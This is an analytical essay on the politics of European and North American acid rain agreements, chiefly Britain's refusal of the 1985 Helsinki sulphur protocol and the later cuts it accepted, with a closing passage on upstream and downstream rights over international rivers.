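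Doubt had been more reasonable in the 1970s. Ivan Rosenqvist, a geology professor in Oslo, attacked the first results of Norway's research programme in 1976, and representatives of foreign governments took up his criticism. The Norwegians reorganized the programme, ran new field experiments, and concluded in 1980 that sulphur from abroad had acidified the waters of southern Norway and killed the fish, though they found no effect on forest growth. Lars Walløe, former chair of the programme's steering committee, recalled that when he presented the results at the Royal Society in London that year, a senior member told him that "every important result obtained by a non-British scientist, must be confirmed".

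### Was 1980 an unfair base year?

Waldegrave used this argument a few days before the Helsinki meeting, when he announced that Britain would not sign. In his written answer in Hansard (1985), he objected that the protocol "takes no account" of the large reductions Britain had made before 1980. His figures were correct. British emissions fell by 24 per cent between 1970 and 1980, and by about another 20 per cent by the end of 1984, for a total fall of about 39 per cent.

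But Sweden and Norway had also cut their sulphur emissions before 1980, without asking for credit. Sweden's emissions had fallen from about 900,000 tonnes in 1970 to 500,000 in the early 1980s, and Norway's had fallen by 30 per cent over a decade. Both promised to cut a further 30 per cent from the 1980 level.

Most of Britain's reduction was also unintentional. Wetstone and Rosencranz attributed the fall in the 1970s mainly to the economic downturn, which reduced coal and oil use, and to the growth of nuclear power. Sydney Chapman, a Conservative MP, pointed out in the January debate that power station emissions were about the same as in 1970. Norway had no reason to care about the motive, since closing a steelworks reduces sulphur as effectively as installing a scrubber. The motive matters more to the claim of fairness, because Britain was asking for credit for an effort it had largely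 not made.

The 1980 base year was also more favourable to Britain than ministers implied. Much of the recession came after 1980, so the emission reductions it caused counted towards the protocol's target. By January 1985 Britain had made about two thirds of the required cut and had nearly nine years left to make the rest. Based on Chapman's figure of 3.72 million tonnes for emissions in 1984, Britain needed to cut about 430,000 tonnes more.

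### Would cuts restore the lakes?

Waldegrave's best argument was that nobody could yet say how much the lakes would improve for a given reduction in sulphur. He told the Commons that conditions in southern Norway seemed to have worsened just when British emissions were falling sharply. He suspected forestry contributed, and he wanted to measure the effect of the cuts already made before asking electricity consumers to pay for more.

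British officials also objected on grounds of cost-effectiveness. Less than a tenth of Britain's sulphur landed in Scandinavia, according to an early OECD study, and Britain would have had to halve its total emissions to halve that amount. This is a real difficulty with one-way harm that spreads over a wide area, but the argument leaves out the benefits outside Scandinavia. The same cut would have reduced the sulphur falling on the European mainland and on Britain itself.

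The forestry explanation was weaker. Chris Smith, a Labour MP, replied that Norwegian lakes above the tree line were even more acid than those below it. Another Labour MP, Peter Hardy, said he had used the argument himself five or six years earlier, when trying to persuade the Norwegians at the Council of Europe to drop their complaints. He gave it up after realizing that thousands of damaged lakes lay where forestry could not be the cause, and came to think Britain had been making excuses.

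Waldegrave also gave evidence against his own case. Measurements in the English Lake District showed that acid deposition had fallen roughly in step with British emissions, so cutting emissions did at least reduce deposition. He agreed that spreading lime, the usual local remedy, could not protect Norway's thousands of small lakes.

He was right to expect a delay, since soils recover slowly from decades of acid. According to the IVL Swedish Environmental Research Institute, salmon have since returned to Norwegian rivers and ecosystems are recovering. This shows that reducing sulphur works, but most countries in the region have cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 90 per cent, so it does not show that a 30 per cent cut would have been enough.

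### Was a fixed commitment unnecessary?

In February 1984 Waldegrave told the Commons that the government had no plans for further specific measures on sulphur (Hansard, 1984). In March the environment ministers of the five Nordic countries wrote to London to urge a 30 per cent cut by 1993. In July the government told the House of Lords that it expected further reductions "to a reasonable timescale" but did not consider a precise commitment "appropriate or necessary" (Hansard, 1984). By the end of the year it aimed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s. Ministers repeated that aim when they refused the protocol in July 1985.

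The offer had the same percentage and base year as the protocol, but it allowed about six more years and was not binding. Sir Hugh Rossi, the Conservative chairman of the Commons Environment Committee, asked how the government meant to reach its target, since it had rejected scrubbers for existing power stations and newer technologies were years away. Waldegrave answered that industrial trends, energy conservation and nuclear power would probably be enough. He admitted that he was not sure of this, and said he would not sign because scrubbers might prove necessary. In its reply to the committee, the government conceded that stronger growth in electricity demand could reverse the fall in emissions.

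This rather undermines the claim that a commitment was unnecessary. If the forecasts had been reliable, signing would have cost Britain nothing. If demand had grown faster than expected, a commitment would have made Britain pay for scrubbers, whereas under an aim the Norwegians would have had to put up with the extra sulphur.

Chapman suggested that Britain should join anyway and state its doubts openly, since some of the other members could not guarantee success either. The Czech scientist Bedřich Moldan recalled at the Stockholm symposium that when Czechoslovakia signed, it was clear that the country could not make the required cut in emissions. Its emissions did fall by almost 90 per cent in the ten years after 1989, but only because the communist government had collapsed and its successors acted. Given Moldan's account, Britain was arguably more honest than Czechoslovakia, because it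 refused to make a promise it was not sure of keeping.

### Winds, chimneys and coal

The arguments make more sense alongside Britain's interests. Britain was the most upwind country in Europe except Ireland. The prevailing westerlies brought it little pollution from across the Atlantic and carried much of its own away. Rossi's committee thought 70 per cent of Britain's sulphur dioxide went abroad, while Wetstone and Rosencranz estimated that nearly half of its industrial emissions crossed the sea.

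Tall chimneys helped the wind carry British sulphur dioxide abroad. A modern power station of 2,000 megawatts had a chimney about 200 metres high, which kept sulphur dioxide at ground level nearby within safe limits. High chimneys released about a third of British sulphur dioxide in 1960 and more than 60 per cent by the early 1980s. Over roughly the same period, concentrations in British towns fell by more than 60 per cent. The Alkali Inspectorate, which regulated large industrial plants, required nothing more than a tall chimney at power stations outside the big urban areas. It had no legal power to order emission cuts to protect the environment abroad.

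In the late 1960s David Clark, later Labour's environment spokesman, took part in a plan to plant trees in the south Pennines. It failed because fumes from power stations in Lancashire stunted the trees' growth. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that produced most of Britain's electricity, told the planners that its high chimneys would soon solve the problem. They did, and trees were later able to grow there. Clark asked how the board could then deny that the same fumes were doing damage in Scandinavia.

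About three quarters of British electricity came from coal, and the government planned to keep using it, partly to protect miners' jobs. The miners' strike of 1984–85 made coal an even more sensitive subject for both main parties. At Labour's 1984 conference, one MP said people might be playing up acid rain to harm the industry during the strike, although the conference did vote for cuts in emissions.

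### What the scrubbers would have cost

Flue gas desulphurization, or scrubbing, removes about 90 per cent of the sulphur from a power station's smoke, usually by reacting it with limestone. In slides for a meeting with Thatcher at Chequers in May 1984, the board estimated that equipping one 2,000-megawatt station would cost £135–160 million. The station would also lose 50 to 75 megawatts of output.

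The same slides showed the cost of meeting various targets. The board had based them on a draft European Community directive to cut sulphur dioxide from large plants by 60 per cent by 1995.

| Cut from 1980 levels | Capital cost by 1995 | Annual cost in 1995 | Capital cost by 2000 | Annual cost in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | £600 million | £140 million | £300 million | £60 million |
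| 60 per cent | £1,400 million | £350 million | £1,200 million | £280 million |

Waiting until 2000 would halve the capital cost of a 30 per cent cut, probably because the board hoped to have six new nuclear stations by then and only two by 1995. Waiting would save much less on a 60 per cent cut. The government's preference for "the end of the 1990s" therefore looks more like a choice of the cheaper date than a response to scientific doubt.

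In the January debate Waldegrave warned against a "crash programme" costing between £1.5 billion and £2 billion, but that was the cost of the European directive, not of the 30% Club. In April 1986 he said that to be certain of meeting the club's target, Britain would have to fit scrubbers at two large power stations, at a capital cost of about £300 million (Hansard, 1986). Rossi's committee estimated that spending £1.5 billion would add about 5 per cent to electricity charges, so on the same proportions the protocol would have added roughly 1 per cent. Britain could have afforded this, but the benefit would have gone largely to other countries. Economists later estimated that Britain would lose from European cooperation unless it was compensated, and nobody offered compensation.

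The board and the National Coal Board also gave £5 million over five years for a study of acid waters by the Royal Society and the Norwegian and Swedish academies of science. The government expected to spend about £1.8 million on acid rain research in 1984–85, according to Hansard (1984). The scientists were to find out what determines whether fish survive in a lake, how far acid deposition was responsible, and what a given reduction in sulphur would change. These were sensible questions, and the academies' involvement gave the work some independence from its sponsors. But the study would not finish until about 1990, and Thatcher cited it as the way to establish the facts before acting. It cost the two boards £1 million a year, far less than the £140 million a year that a 30 per cent cut might require. The study eventually confirmed the main Norwegian conclusions.

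Several MPs thought the board had too much influence. Waldegrave assured the Commons that it did not advise his department. But Nicholson's briefing lists Waldegrave among those due at Chequers, where the director of the board's research laboratories was to give one of the presentations and the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, was to join the discussion. One of the board's slides showed a chart of barley yields under the title "A little bit of sulphur does you good!" Nicholson had warned Thatcher that Marshall might use the occasion to argue the board's case, and advised her to keep the discussion to science and technology. His briefing suggests that she also had advice the board did not control.

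### The committee that disagreed

Rossi's committee had seven Conservative members, three Labour and one Liberal. After visiting West Germany, Norway and Sweden in 1984, it recommended unanimously that Britain should join the 30% Club at once and support the European directive. The government rejected both recommendations and accepted the other 19, which were mostly on research and monitoring.

The committee's most awkward findings were that large areas of Britain had no air quality monitoring and that hardly anyone had studied the corrosion of buildings for two decades. MPs cited 57 acidified lochs in Scotland, fishless waters in Wales and Cumbria, and a government research institute's estimate that acid emissions had cost British farmers and growers £200 million in lost production. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, the government was acting on a low estimate of Britain's vulnerability,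 which it had done little to check. The estimate had some basis, since Britain had nothing like the damage in the Black Forest or southern Norway, as Rossi acknowledged.

### What staying out achieved

By refusing, Britain kept the right to decide whether and when to fit scrubbers, and avoided a legal duty that might have cost £300 million. When Clark asked in April 1986 whether the government would sign, Waldegrave answered only "No".

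The protocol went ahead without Britain, and negotiators did not weaken its target. They kept the 1980 base year and the 1993 deadline, and conceded only a line in the preamble saying that some countries would contribute to reducing pollution without signing. The protocol took effect on 2 September 1987, ninety days after Austria became the sixteenth state to ratify it. Britain remained under pressure because the European directive was still being negotiated, and it later accepted cuts through the Community. Meanwhile, MPs from several parties complained that the country was losing its neighbours' goodwill.

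The protocol left out the country that sent Norway the most sulphur. British emissions still kept falling. In November 1986 a Labour MP, Allan Roberts, put the reduction at about 26 per cent, apparently since 1980, and attributed it to the closure of British industry (Hansard, 1986). Norway was therefore already getting most of the cut it had asked for, but it had no assurance that the cut would last if British industry recovered.

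## What made West Germany, Britain and the United States accept cuts they had resisted?

In 1979 West Germany and Britain kept a percentage cut in sulphur out of the European air pollution convention. In 1982 the United States rejected a Canadian proposal to halve emissions in eastern North America. All three later accepted deep cuts, mostly adopting them at home before signing international commitments. The main question is therefore why each government changed its mind about cutting emissions from its own power stations.

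### West Germany's forests

In 1975, with unemployment rising after the oil shock, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt met industrialists and union leaders at Schloss Gymnich, near Cologne. The unions agreed that economic questions should come before environmental ones. The government proposed no new environmental legislation until 1978, set no national target for sulphur and called for more research. According to Sprinz and Wahl's *Reversing Course*, Scandinavian appeals made no difference, although ministry experts knew by the late 1970s that tall chimneys were sending sulphur long distances.

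What did make a difference was damage to German trees. In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and his colleagues published results from the Solling hills that linked sulphur to dying forests. Ulrich thought that acid deposition was releasing aluminium from the soil, which can poison roots. The magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on forest death in November 1981. A year later a report by the federal and state governments put the damaged share of the forest at 7.7 per cent. The next two surveys found 10 per cent in 1983 and 17 per cent in 1984, counting only trees with at least moderate damage. (The figure of just over half that Albin cited presumably includes slight damage.)

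The West German government asked the European Community in June 1982 to give air pollution more priority, and in July 1983 its own Ordinance on Large Combustion Plants took effect, covering plants with a heat input above 50 megawatts. Those above 300 megawatts could emit no more than 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of flue gas and had to keep at least 85 per cent of the sulphur in their fuel out of the air, so most coal-fired stations needed scrubbers. Earlier rules had applied only to new plants, but the ordinance gave existing plants until mid-1988 to comply, unless their owners agreed to close them after a limited number of further operating hours.

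West German emissions were more than 30 per cent below their 1980 level by 1986, seven years before the Helsinki deadline. Some of this fall probably came from cleaner fuel and nuclear power, since the ordinance's deadline for existing plants was still two years away. Emissions from East and West Germany together fell 58 per cent, from 7.5 million tonnes in 1980 to 3.2 million in 1993, but the closure of East German industry contributed to that. *The Large Combustion Plant Directive* (Ramus, 1991) cited an official estimate that the ordinance had cost 50 billion Deutschmarks since 1983.

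Self-interest explains why West Germany moved towards accepting cuts. Sprinz and Wahl put the damage to buildings and materials alone at 3 to 4 billion Deutschmarks a year, while a 30 per cent cut in sulphur would have cost the country about 1.4 billion a year. The cut would have prevented only part of that damage, but the damage figure leaves out forests and health. West Germany had come to resemble the source state in the earlier example where more of the damage falls at home. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for how strict the ordinance was, because forestry was a small part of the economy. Sprinz and Wahl point to the place of forests in German culture and identity, which estimates of timber losses would not include.

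They also rate the influence of the Green Party as extremely high. The Greens then had conservative as well as left-wing members and could take votes from both main parties. But they entered the federal parliament only in March 1983, nine months after the government had approached the Community. Their success in state elections, and the threat of more, may have helped cause the change in policy, but their seats in parliament could only have helped entrench it. Helmut Kohl replaced Schmidt in October 1982, which was also too late to have started the change. But Kohl's interior minister, Friedrich Zimmermann, who was from Bavaria, fought hard for the ordinance, and the Bavarian government, whose forests were suffering, helped tighten the draft in the upper house.

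West Germans' new belief that sulphur was killing their forests explains the country's change of position better than general concern for the environment does, because 80 to 90 per cent of them had thought environmental protection important since the early 1970s. The belief was only partly right. The government spent about 250 million Deutschmarks on some 660 research projects between 1982 and 1988, which found that forest damage had many causes. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019) call the alarms "often exaggerated" in *Acid rain and air pollution*, a history written largely by scientists who worked on the problem. Norway had much better evidence about its lakes, but that evidence had not persuaded the West German government.

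German industry disliked the ordinance but soon had reason to want other countries to adopt similar rules. Companies that had to pay for scrubbers did not want to compete with foreign companies that didn't have to, so they pressed the government to seek the same rules for the whole Community. Other German companies had adapted Japanese scrubber technology and hoped to export it. These interests help explain why West Germany pushed so hard for similar rules abroad, but not why it changed its own policy in the first place, which industry had not asked it to do.

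### Britain and the Community

The European Commission responded in December 1983 with a draft directive, written by a German official, that closely resembled the German ordinance. It would have required every member state to cut sulphur dioxide from large combustion plants by 60 per cent, and nitrogen oxides and dust by 40 per cent, from 1980 levels by the end of 1995. The Commission presented the draft as a measure to remove distortions of competition, because the Community's treaty did not yet mention the environment.

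The same percentage cut would have cost the members very different amounts. Large plants produced 76 per cent of Britain's sulphur dioxide, compared with 55 per cent of France's and 45 per cent of Italy's. France and Belgium were replacing coal with nuclear power, so they could expect much of the cut to happen anyway. Britain led the opposition, with support from Luxembourg, Greece and Ireland.

The directive needed a unanimous vote, so Britain could block it alone. The Commission tried to isolate Britain by offering the other objectors temporary exemptions. This stopped working in January 1986, when Spain and Portugal, which both planned to burn more coal, joined the Community and became Britain's allies. The Commission then tried to persuade Britain instead.

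Four successive presidencies of the Council, the body in which the member governments vote, then weakened the proposal. The Dutch replaced the common percentage with national targets based on factors such as population and national income. The British, who held the chair in the second half of 1986, suggested targets based on what each government could accept politically, with more time to meet them. The Belgians took new plants out of the national totals, and the Danes extended the deadlines again. When the Council adopted the directive in November 1988, it allowed Greece, Portugal and Ireland to increase their emissions and gave Spain a special exemption.

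Britain had meanwhile changed its policy. In September 1986 the Central Electricity Generating Board backed scrubbers at Drax in Yorkshire and at future coal-fired stations, and asked to fit them to the equivalent of three 2,000-megawatt stations over twelve years. In 1988 Britain accepted the directive, and in 1994 it signed the second sulphur protocol, adopted in Oslo.

| Agreement | Sources covered | Britain's cut in sulphur dioxide from 1980 levels |
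|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Protocol, 1985 (refused) | All | 30 per cent by 1993 |
| Large Combustion Plant Directive, 1988 | Existing large plants | 20 per cent by 1993, 40 per cent by 1998, 60 per cent by 2003 |
| Oslo Protocol, 1994 | All | 50 per cent by 2000, 70 per cent by 2005, 80 per cent by 2010 |

The directive at first required a smaller cut than the Helsinki protocol, which Britain had refused. A 20 per cent cut in sources that produced 76 per cent of Britain's sulphur emissions would reduce the total by about 15 per cent, half of what Helsinki required by the same year. The final stage, a 60 per cent cut in those sources, would reduce the total by about 46 per cent. The Commission had first proposed the same 60 per cent cut for existing plants, with a deadline eight years earlier.

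Several things changed in Britain between 1985 and 1994, and they help explain different decisions.

The official explanation for Britain's change of policy in 1986 is new evidence, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The chairman of the Central Electricity Generating Board, now Lord Marshall, had said that policy would follow the results of the £5 million study of acid waters, but he changed his mind before the scientists had issued their first report. Ramus thinks Marshall's tour of damaged lakes in Scandinavia influenced him as much as any new finding. Margaret Thatcher also visited Norway that year and met Gro Harlem Brundtland, by then its prime minister.

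Evidence of damage within Britain had also improved. Researchers at University College London had studied sediment from lochs in Galloway, in south-west Scotland. Its layers preserve the remains of diatoms, microscopic algae whose species vary with the acidity of the water. The lochs had begun to acidify in the nineteenth century, well before the modern conifer plantations, and one with no plantation around it had acidified too. This undermined the argument that forestry was to blame, in Scotland and by implication in Norway. It probably made the Norwegian case harder to dismiss, but the first results dated from 1983, so they cannot have been decisive on their own.

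The miners' defeat in the coal strike, which ended in March 1985, made it politically easier to raise the cost of coal. Ramus thinks the strike probably influenced Thatcher's attitude.

The effect of pressure from the rest of the Community is harder to assess. Stanley Clinton Davis, the environment commissioner from 1985 to 1989, complained that Britain kept changing its argument. Ministers first denied that the emissions did harm, then disputed that they were killing forests, then said that fitting scrubbers to three power stations would be enough, and finally argued that Britain's plants were the wrong age to justify fitting them to all fourteen. The energy researcher Jim Skea judged that the emerging compromise "little more than codified the current abatement plans" of most members. Ramus replies that some governments may have made those plans because they knew the directive was coming.

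Arithmetic suggests that the directive required larger cuts than Britain had planned. If the fourteen stations were of similar size, scrubbers at three would have removed about 19 per cent of the sulphur. Falls in emissions since 1980 could make up some of the difference in the 1990s, but could hardly be enough for the 60 per cent cut due by 2003.

Electricity privatization best explains when Britain agreed. The Conservatives promised privatization in their 1987 manifesto and published detailed plans early in 1988. Investors would want to know what pollution rules the new companies faced, and they could learn this from a directive with fixed targets up to 2003. Ramus infers this motive from the sequence of events, but it would explain why a government that had objected to the directive for five years settled within months of publishing its privatization plans.

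Cheap gas came too late to influence either decision. The Community discouraged burning natural gas in power stations until 1991. The privatized companies then built gas-fired stations as fast as they could, because these were cheap and quick to build. Gas, which contains hardly any sulphur, rose from almost nothing to more than a third of British electricity by the end of the decade. The companies fitted scrubbers at only two existing stations in the 1990s, Drax and Ratcliffe-on-Soar, with about 6,000 megawatts between them, and otherwise relied on gas and low-sulphur coal. At Oslo in 1994, Britain could therefore promise much larger cuts than those it had refused at Helsinki, at a much lower cost than the board's 1984 slides had implied.

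### Ohio, Maine and Ontario

Sulphur crossed the border between the United States and Canada in both directions, but far more of it went north. American sources, many of them coal-fired power stations in the Ohio valley, accounted for roughly half of the acid sulphur that fell on eastern Canada. In August 1980 the two governments signed a memorandum that committed them to negotiate an agreement. Ronald Reagan became president five months later. In 1982 Canada offered to halve its eastern emissions by 1990 if the United States did the same. Reagan's administration replied that the subject needed more research.

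Canada then went ahead alone. In 1985 the federal government and the seven eastern provinces agreed to halve sulphur dioxide emissions from 1980 levels by 1994. This addressed the complaint that Canada's own smelters were among the largest sources on the continent, but it did not change American policy. Reagan and the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, each appointed a special envoy, and in 1986 the envoys recommended a $5 billion programme to demonstrate cleaner ways of burning coal. Reagan endorsed the programme but not a limit on emissions.

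Canada's most useful allies were New York and the New England states. Wind carried sulphur from Ohio to these states as well as to Ontario, and it acidified lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains. The states suffered the same one-way harm as Canada, but they had US senators to represent them and could sue.

New York and several other states first sought cuts through the courts. A section of the Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to make states revise their pollution plans if American emissions were endangering people or property in another country, provided that country gave the United States similar rights. In January 1981, a week before Reagan took office, the head of the agency wrote that acid deposition met this test. The states sued to make the agency act on the finding, and in 1985 a district court ordered it to do so. The federal appeals court in Washington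 reversed the order in 1986 because the agency had made the finding without notifying the public and inviting comment.

Congress also resisted controls at first, and never sent Reagan an acid rain bill to veto. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Democrats until the end of 1988, represented West Virginia, where miners dug high-sulphur coal. John Dingell of Michigan chaired the House committee responsible for clean air and was protecting the car industry from other parts of the same legislation. Members from the Midwest feared that their constituents' electricity bills would rise sharply to benefit people elsewhere.

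Both obstacles shrank in January 1989. George H. W. Bush, who had promised in his campaign to act on acid rain, replaced Reagan. George Mitchell of Maine, a downwind state, had sponsored acid rain bills for years and replaced Byrd as majority leader. Bush proposed a bill that summer and signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990. The amendments were meant to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level, and they eventually limited power stations to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of their 1980 emissions.

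Because the two changes happened in the same month, it is hard to say which mattered more. Downwind states had asked for a law throughout the 1980s and not got one, so their pressure was not enough without the president's support. But a president from Reagan's party had reason to act largely because voters in those states, and many others, wanted a law.

The law's design also reduced opposition. Power stations received allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, one ton per allowance, and a company that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not. Congress gave stations in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois an extra 200,000 allowances a year for the first five years, in effect a side payment to source states that cost the Treasury nothing. Cuts were also becoming cheaper because railway deregulation in 1980 had lowered freight rates, which allowed low-sulphur coal from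 Wyoming to compete in the Midwest.

New science seems to have influenced the United States less than West Germany. Grennfelt and colleagues recall that members of Congress toured research sites in Europe while preparing the law. But the government's ten-year study, which cost about half a billion dollars, found less damage to American lakes and forests than many had feared, and Congress passed the law before the final assessment appeared.

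Bush and Mulroney signed the Air Quality Agreement in Ottawa on 13 March 1991. The American commitment on sulphur repeated what Congress had enacted four months earlier, and the Canadian one largely repeated Canada's existing programme. But Canada now had an international promise from the United States, not just an American law that a later Congress could repeal. The agreement also required each country to notify and consult the other about new projects likely to cause significant pollution across the border. Sulphur dioxide emissions in both countries fell by about 80 per cent between 1980 and 2015.

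### Targets based on what ecosystems can tolerate

In 1988, European governments decided to base the successor to the Helsinki Protocol on critical loads, or how much acid each ecosystem could tolerate. They began negotiating it in 1990. Grennfelt and colleagues recall that scientists were sceptical at first, and that industry and negotiators had asked for a sounder basis than a round percentage. Each country mapped its own critical loads, using manuals prepared in the Netherlands.

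The maps divided Europe into squares. For each square, modellers compared the sulphur that fell there with the amount that 95 per cent of its ecosystems could tolerate. Eliminating the whole excess was impossible in some places, so negotiators worked from a plan to cut it by 60 per cent. If a square received 10 units of sulphur and could tolerate 4, the excess was 6 units, and the plan would reduce deposition by 3.6 units to 6.4.

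A computer model from IIASA, the Austrian institute whose cost curves Mäler had used, then calculated the cheapest set of national cuts that would achieve this everywhere. Suppose half of every tonne emitted in country A lands in a sensitive square, but only a tenth of every tonne from country B. If a cut costs $300 a tonne in A and $100 in B, keeping a tonne out of the square costs $600 through cuts in A and $1,000 through cuts in B. The cheapest plan would therefore start with cuts in A, although they cost three times as much per tonne cut.

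The results were starting points for bargaining, and the final targets varied widely. Germany agreed to cut emissions by 83 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000 and by 87 per cent by 2005, whereas Spain's target for 2000 was 35 per cent and Ireland's 30 per cent. Britain, Ireland, Spain and Greece, which had all stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol, ratified this one. The United States has ratified neither protocol.

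Differentiated targets are easier to accept partly because countries can no longer use the excuse that a common formula treats them unfairly. Britain could not complain about the choice of base year, since its target had been calculated for Britain. The method also answered Britain's best argument from 1985, that nobody could say what a given cut would achieve. British officials had come to favour critical loads because the approach seemed to mean that they would pay only for cuts that protected something. Environmental groups and Scandinavians accepted the idea too, but thought it implied cuts of 75 to 80 per cent. Britain's target of 80 per cent suggests that they were right, although Britain had until 2010 to meet it.

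Another explanation is that the targets required little beyond what governments had already planned. In November 1993 Germany announced a goal of cutting emissions by 84 per cent. In June 1994 it promised a slightly smaller cut for 2000, which it expected to achieve without new measures. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, describes a study in which the economists Finus and Tjøtta simulated how far each country would cut emissions if it considered only its own costs and damage. The Oslo targets were very close to the simulated cuts. If this explanation is right, critical loads helped governments agree on a text, but the agreement added little to what they would have done separately.

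### Did the Helsinki Protocol reduce emissions?

The same suspicion applies to the first protocol. Its members cut their emissions by far more than 30 per cent, but countries chose whether to join, and those that expected to meet the target anyway had the least reason to refuse. *Common versus Differentiated Goals in the Face of Between-Country Inequities* (Forster 2010), a student paper that draws on a legal study by Churchill and colleagues, reports that by 1985, when countries were asked to sign, ten had already cut emissions by more than the target required. *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors* (Sprinz 1992), an earlier comparison of European countries, found that support for acid rain rules depended more on the cost of regulation and access to technology than on international factors such as pollution from abroad.

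A fair test must therefore estimate what the members would have done without the protocol. *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Ringquist and Kostadinova, 2005) studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and tried to correct for the fact that countries chose whether to join. It found that emissions fell significantly in the countries that ratified, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

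Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011), in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002 to estimate how the Helsinki and Oslo Protocols affected emissions. For each protocol, they compared the later change in emissions in countries that had ratified it with the change in countries that had not (difference-in-differences). They also allowed each country its own curved trend, so that declines already under way would not be attributed to the protocol. They found no significant effect from either protocol. The result seems to depend on how trends are handled, since an earlier draft, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), treated them more simply and put the effect of Helsinki at about 3 per cent a year.

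Isaksen argued that country-specific trends can absorb the very effect that researchers are looking for. If a treaty makes emissions fall steadily for years, a flexible trend will fit the fall and leave nothing for the treaty to explain. Isaksen's alternative was to build a "synthetic" twin for each of 12 ratifying countries, a weighted average of countries that had not ratified. The weights add up to one, and they make the twin resemble the real country as closely as possible before 1980, above all in its emissions. The estimated effect in any later year is

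*effect = actual emissions − Σ (weight of country j × emissions of country j)*

with emissions measured per person and set at 100 just before the period begins. Isaksen left out Germany and the eastern bloc, where political upheaval would have swamped any effect of the protocol.

By 1993 emissions in the ratifying countries were 49 per cent below their 1980 level, while those of their synthetic twins were 27 per cent lower. The difference, about 22 percentage points, is the protocol's estimated effect. No single country's result was statistically significant, but the average effect was significant at the 1 per cent level in the main test and at the 10 per cent level in a stricter test that allowed for similarities between neighbouring countries.

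Isaksen's result depends most on the year from which the effect is counted. Isaksen started in 1980, just after governments signed the original convention, because they may have begun cutting in expectation of a binding target. Counting from 1987, when the protocol entered into force, made the effect small and insignificant. Nearly all of the gap between the real countries and their twins had opened by 1985. The protocol was signed in July of that year, so it can't have caused this directly, although the convention and the Nordic campaign for a 30 per cent cut may have.

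Isaksen acknowledges another possibility, that countries whose emissions were falling in the early 1980s were more inclined to ratify. France's emissions, for example, fell much faster than those of the combination of countries chosen to match its emissions in the 1970s, but France was also rapidly building nuclear power stations, mainly to reduce its dependence on imported oil. The matching does not remove this problem, because most of the new reactors started up after the 1970s.

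The choice of comparison countries may introduce an error in the other direction, understating what the negotiations achieved. Britain and the United States, which had refused to join, were among the four countries that appeared most often in the synthetic twins, and pressure from their neighbours may have made them cut more than they otherwise would have. When Isaksen removed every non-ratifying member of the 1979 convention from the comparison, the estimated average effect for 1980 to 1994 rose from 18 to 28 per cent.

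## How have upstream states resisted downstream demands over rivers?

A river usually runs one way, whereas most European countries both sent and received sulphur. The upstream state can dam or divert the river, and the downstream state can do little on the river itself in return. Upstream states have occasionally denied that they owe their neighbours anything. More often they have accepted a general duty to be fair but refused anything that seemed to give downstream states a veto.

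### Who is entitled to the water?

In the early 1890s, farmers in Colorado and New Mexico took so much water from the Rio Grande that farmers around Ciudad Juárez in Mexico, who had long irrigated from the river, ran short. Mexico complained, and the US Secretary of State asked the attorney general, Judson Harmon, whether the United States was breaking international law. Harmon replied on 12 December 1895 that it was not. He reasoned that a nation's jurisdiction within its own territory is absolute unless it agrees to a limit, and he found no such limit in the treaties with Mexico or in general principles of law. In his view, whether to leave Mexico some water was a question of policy.

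Lawyers call this position absolute territorial sovereignty, or the Harmon doctrine. The United States soon stopped acting on it. In 1906 it promised Mexico 60,000 acre-feet of Rio Grande water a year (about 74 million cubic metres), although it insisted that this was a courtesy and that Mexico had no legal claim. By the 1930s, when smoke from Trail was damaging American farms, the United States was itself asking a tribunal to restrict what a company could do in Canada.

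Some downstream states have made the opposite claim, that a river must reach them with its natural flow undisturbed. Taken literally, the Harmon Doctrine would let Ethiopia dry up the Blue Nile, while a right to undisturbed flow would forbid any Ethiopian irrigation that measurably reduced the water reaching Egypt.

The accepted compromise is equitable and reasonable use, under which each state on a river may use a fair share of it. The UN Watercourses Convention of 1997 lists seven factors for deciding what is fair, including the population that depends on the river, existing and potential uses, and the availability of alternatives. The convention doesn't rank these factors, so Egypt can cite its existing farms and lack of other water, while Ethiopia can cite its potential uses and its poverty.

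Equitable use can also conflict with the no-harm rule. Zeitoun pointed out in *The relevance of international water law to later-developing upstream states* that downstream states usually developed their rivers first, because people had settled the flat, fertile land near the mouth. Once farms and cities there depend on the whole flow, almost any upstream project will harm them. Lawyers increasingly recognize that heavy downstream use can also harm the upstream state by closing off its future uses of the river.

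### Lake Lanoux

A dispute in the Pyrenees established how much say a downstream state has over a neighbour's project. Lake Lanoux lies in France, and its water naturally runs into the Carol, which flows into Spain. France wanted to send the water down a steeper route on the French side to generate electricity. It offered to return an equal volume to the Carol through a tunnel, as Quimbee's *Spain v. France (Lac Lanoux Arbitration)* explains. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty between the two countries required France to get its agreement before starting. The Arbitral Tribunal's award, *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957), records that Spain also feared for its rights and interests in the water.

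The tribunal ruled for France. Neither the treaty nor international law in general required France to get Spain's prior agreement. Such a requirement would have amounted to a Spanish veto over what France did on its own territory. But France had to consult Spain in good faith and give reasonable weight to its interests. A state would breach this duty if, for example, it broke off talks without justification or systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals.

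The case was easy in one respect because Spain would still receive the same amount of water, so the award doesn't settle what happens when an upstream state keeps the water. The tribunal noted that Spain might have had a better claim if it had argued that the returned water would be polluted or too warm. France and Spain signed an agreement on the lake in July 1958, even though the tribunal had held eight months earlier that France didn't need one.

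### The vote of 1997

The UN General Assembly adopted the Watercourses Convention on 21 May 1997 by 103 votes to 3, with 27 abstentions. China, Turkey and Burundi voted against it. They could not block the convention because a majority was enough to adopt it, but they could decline to join.

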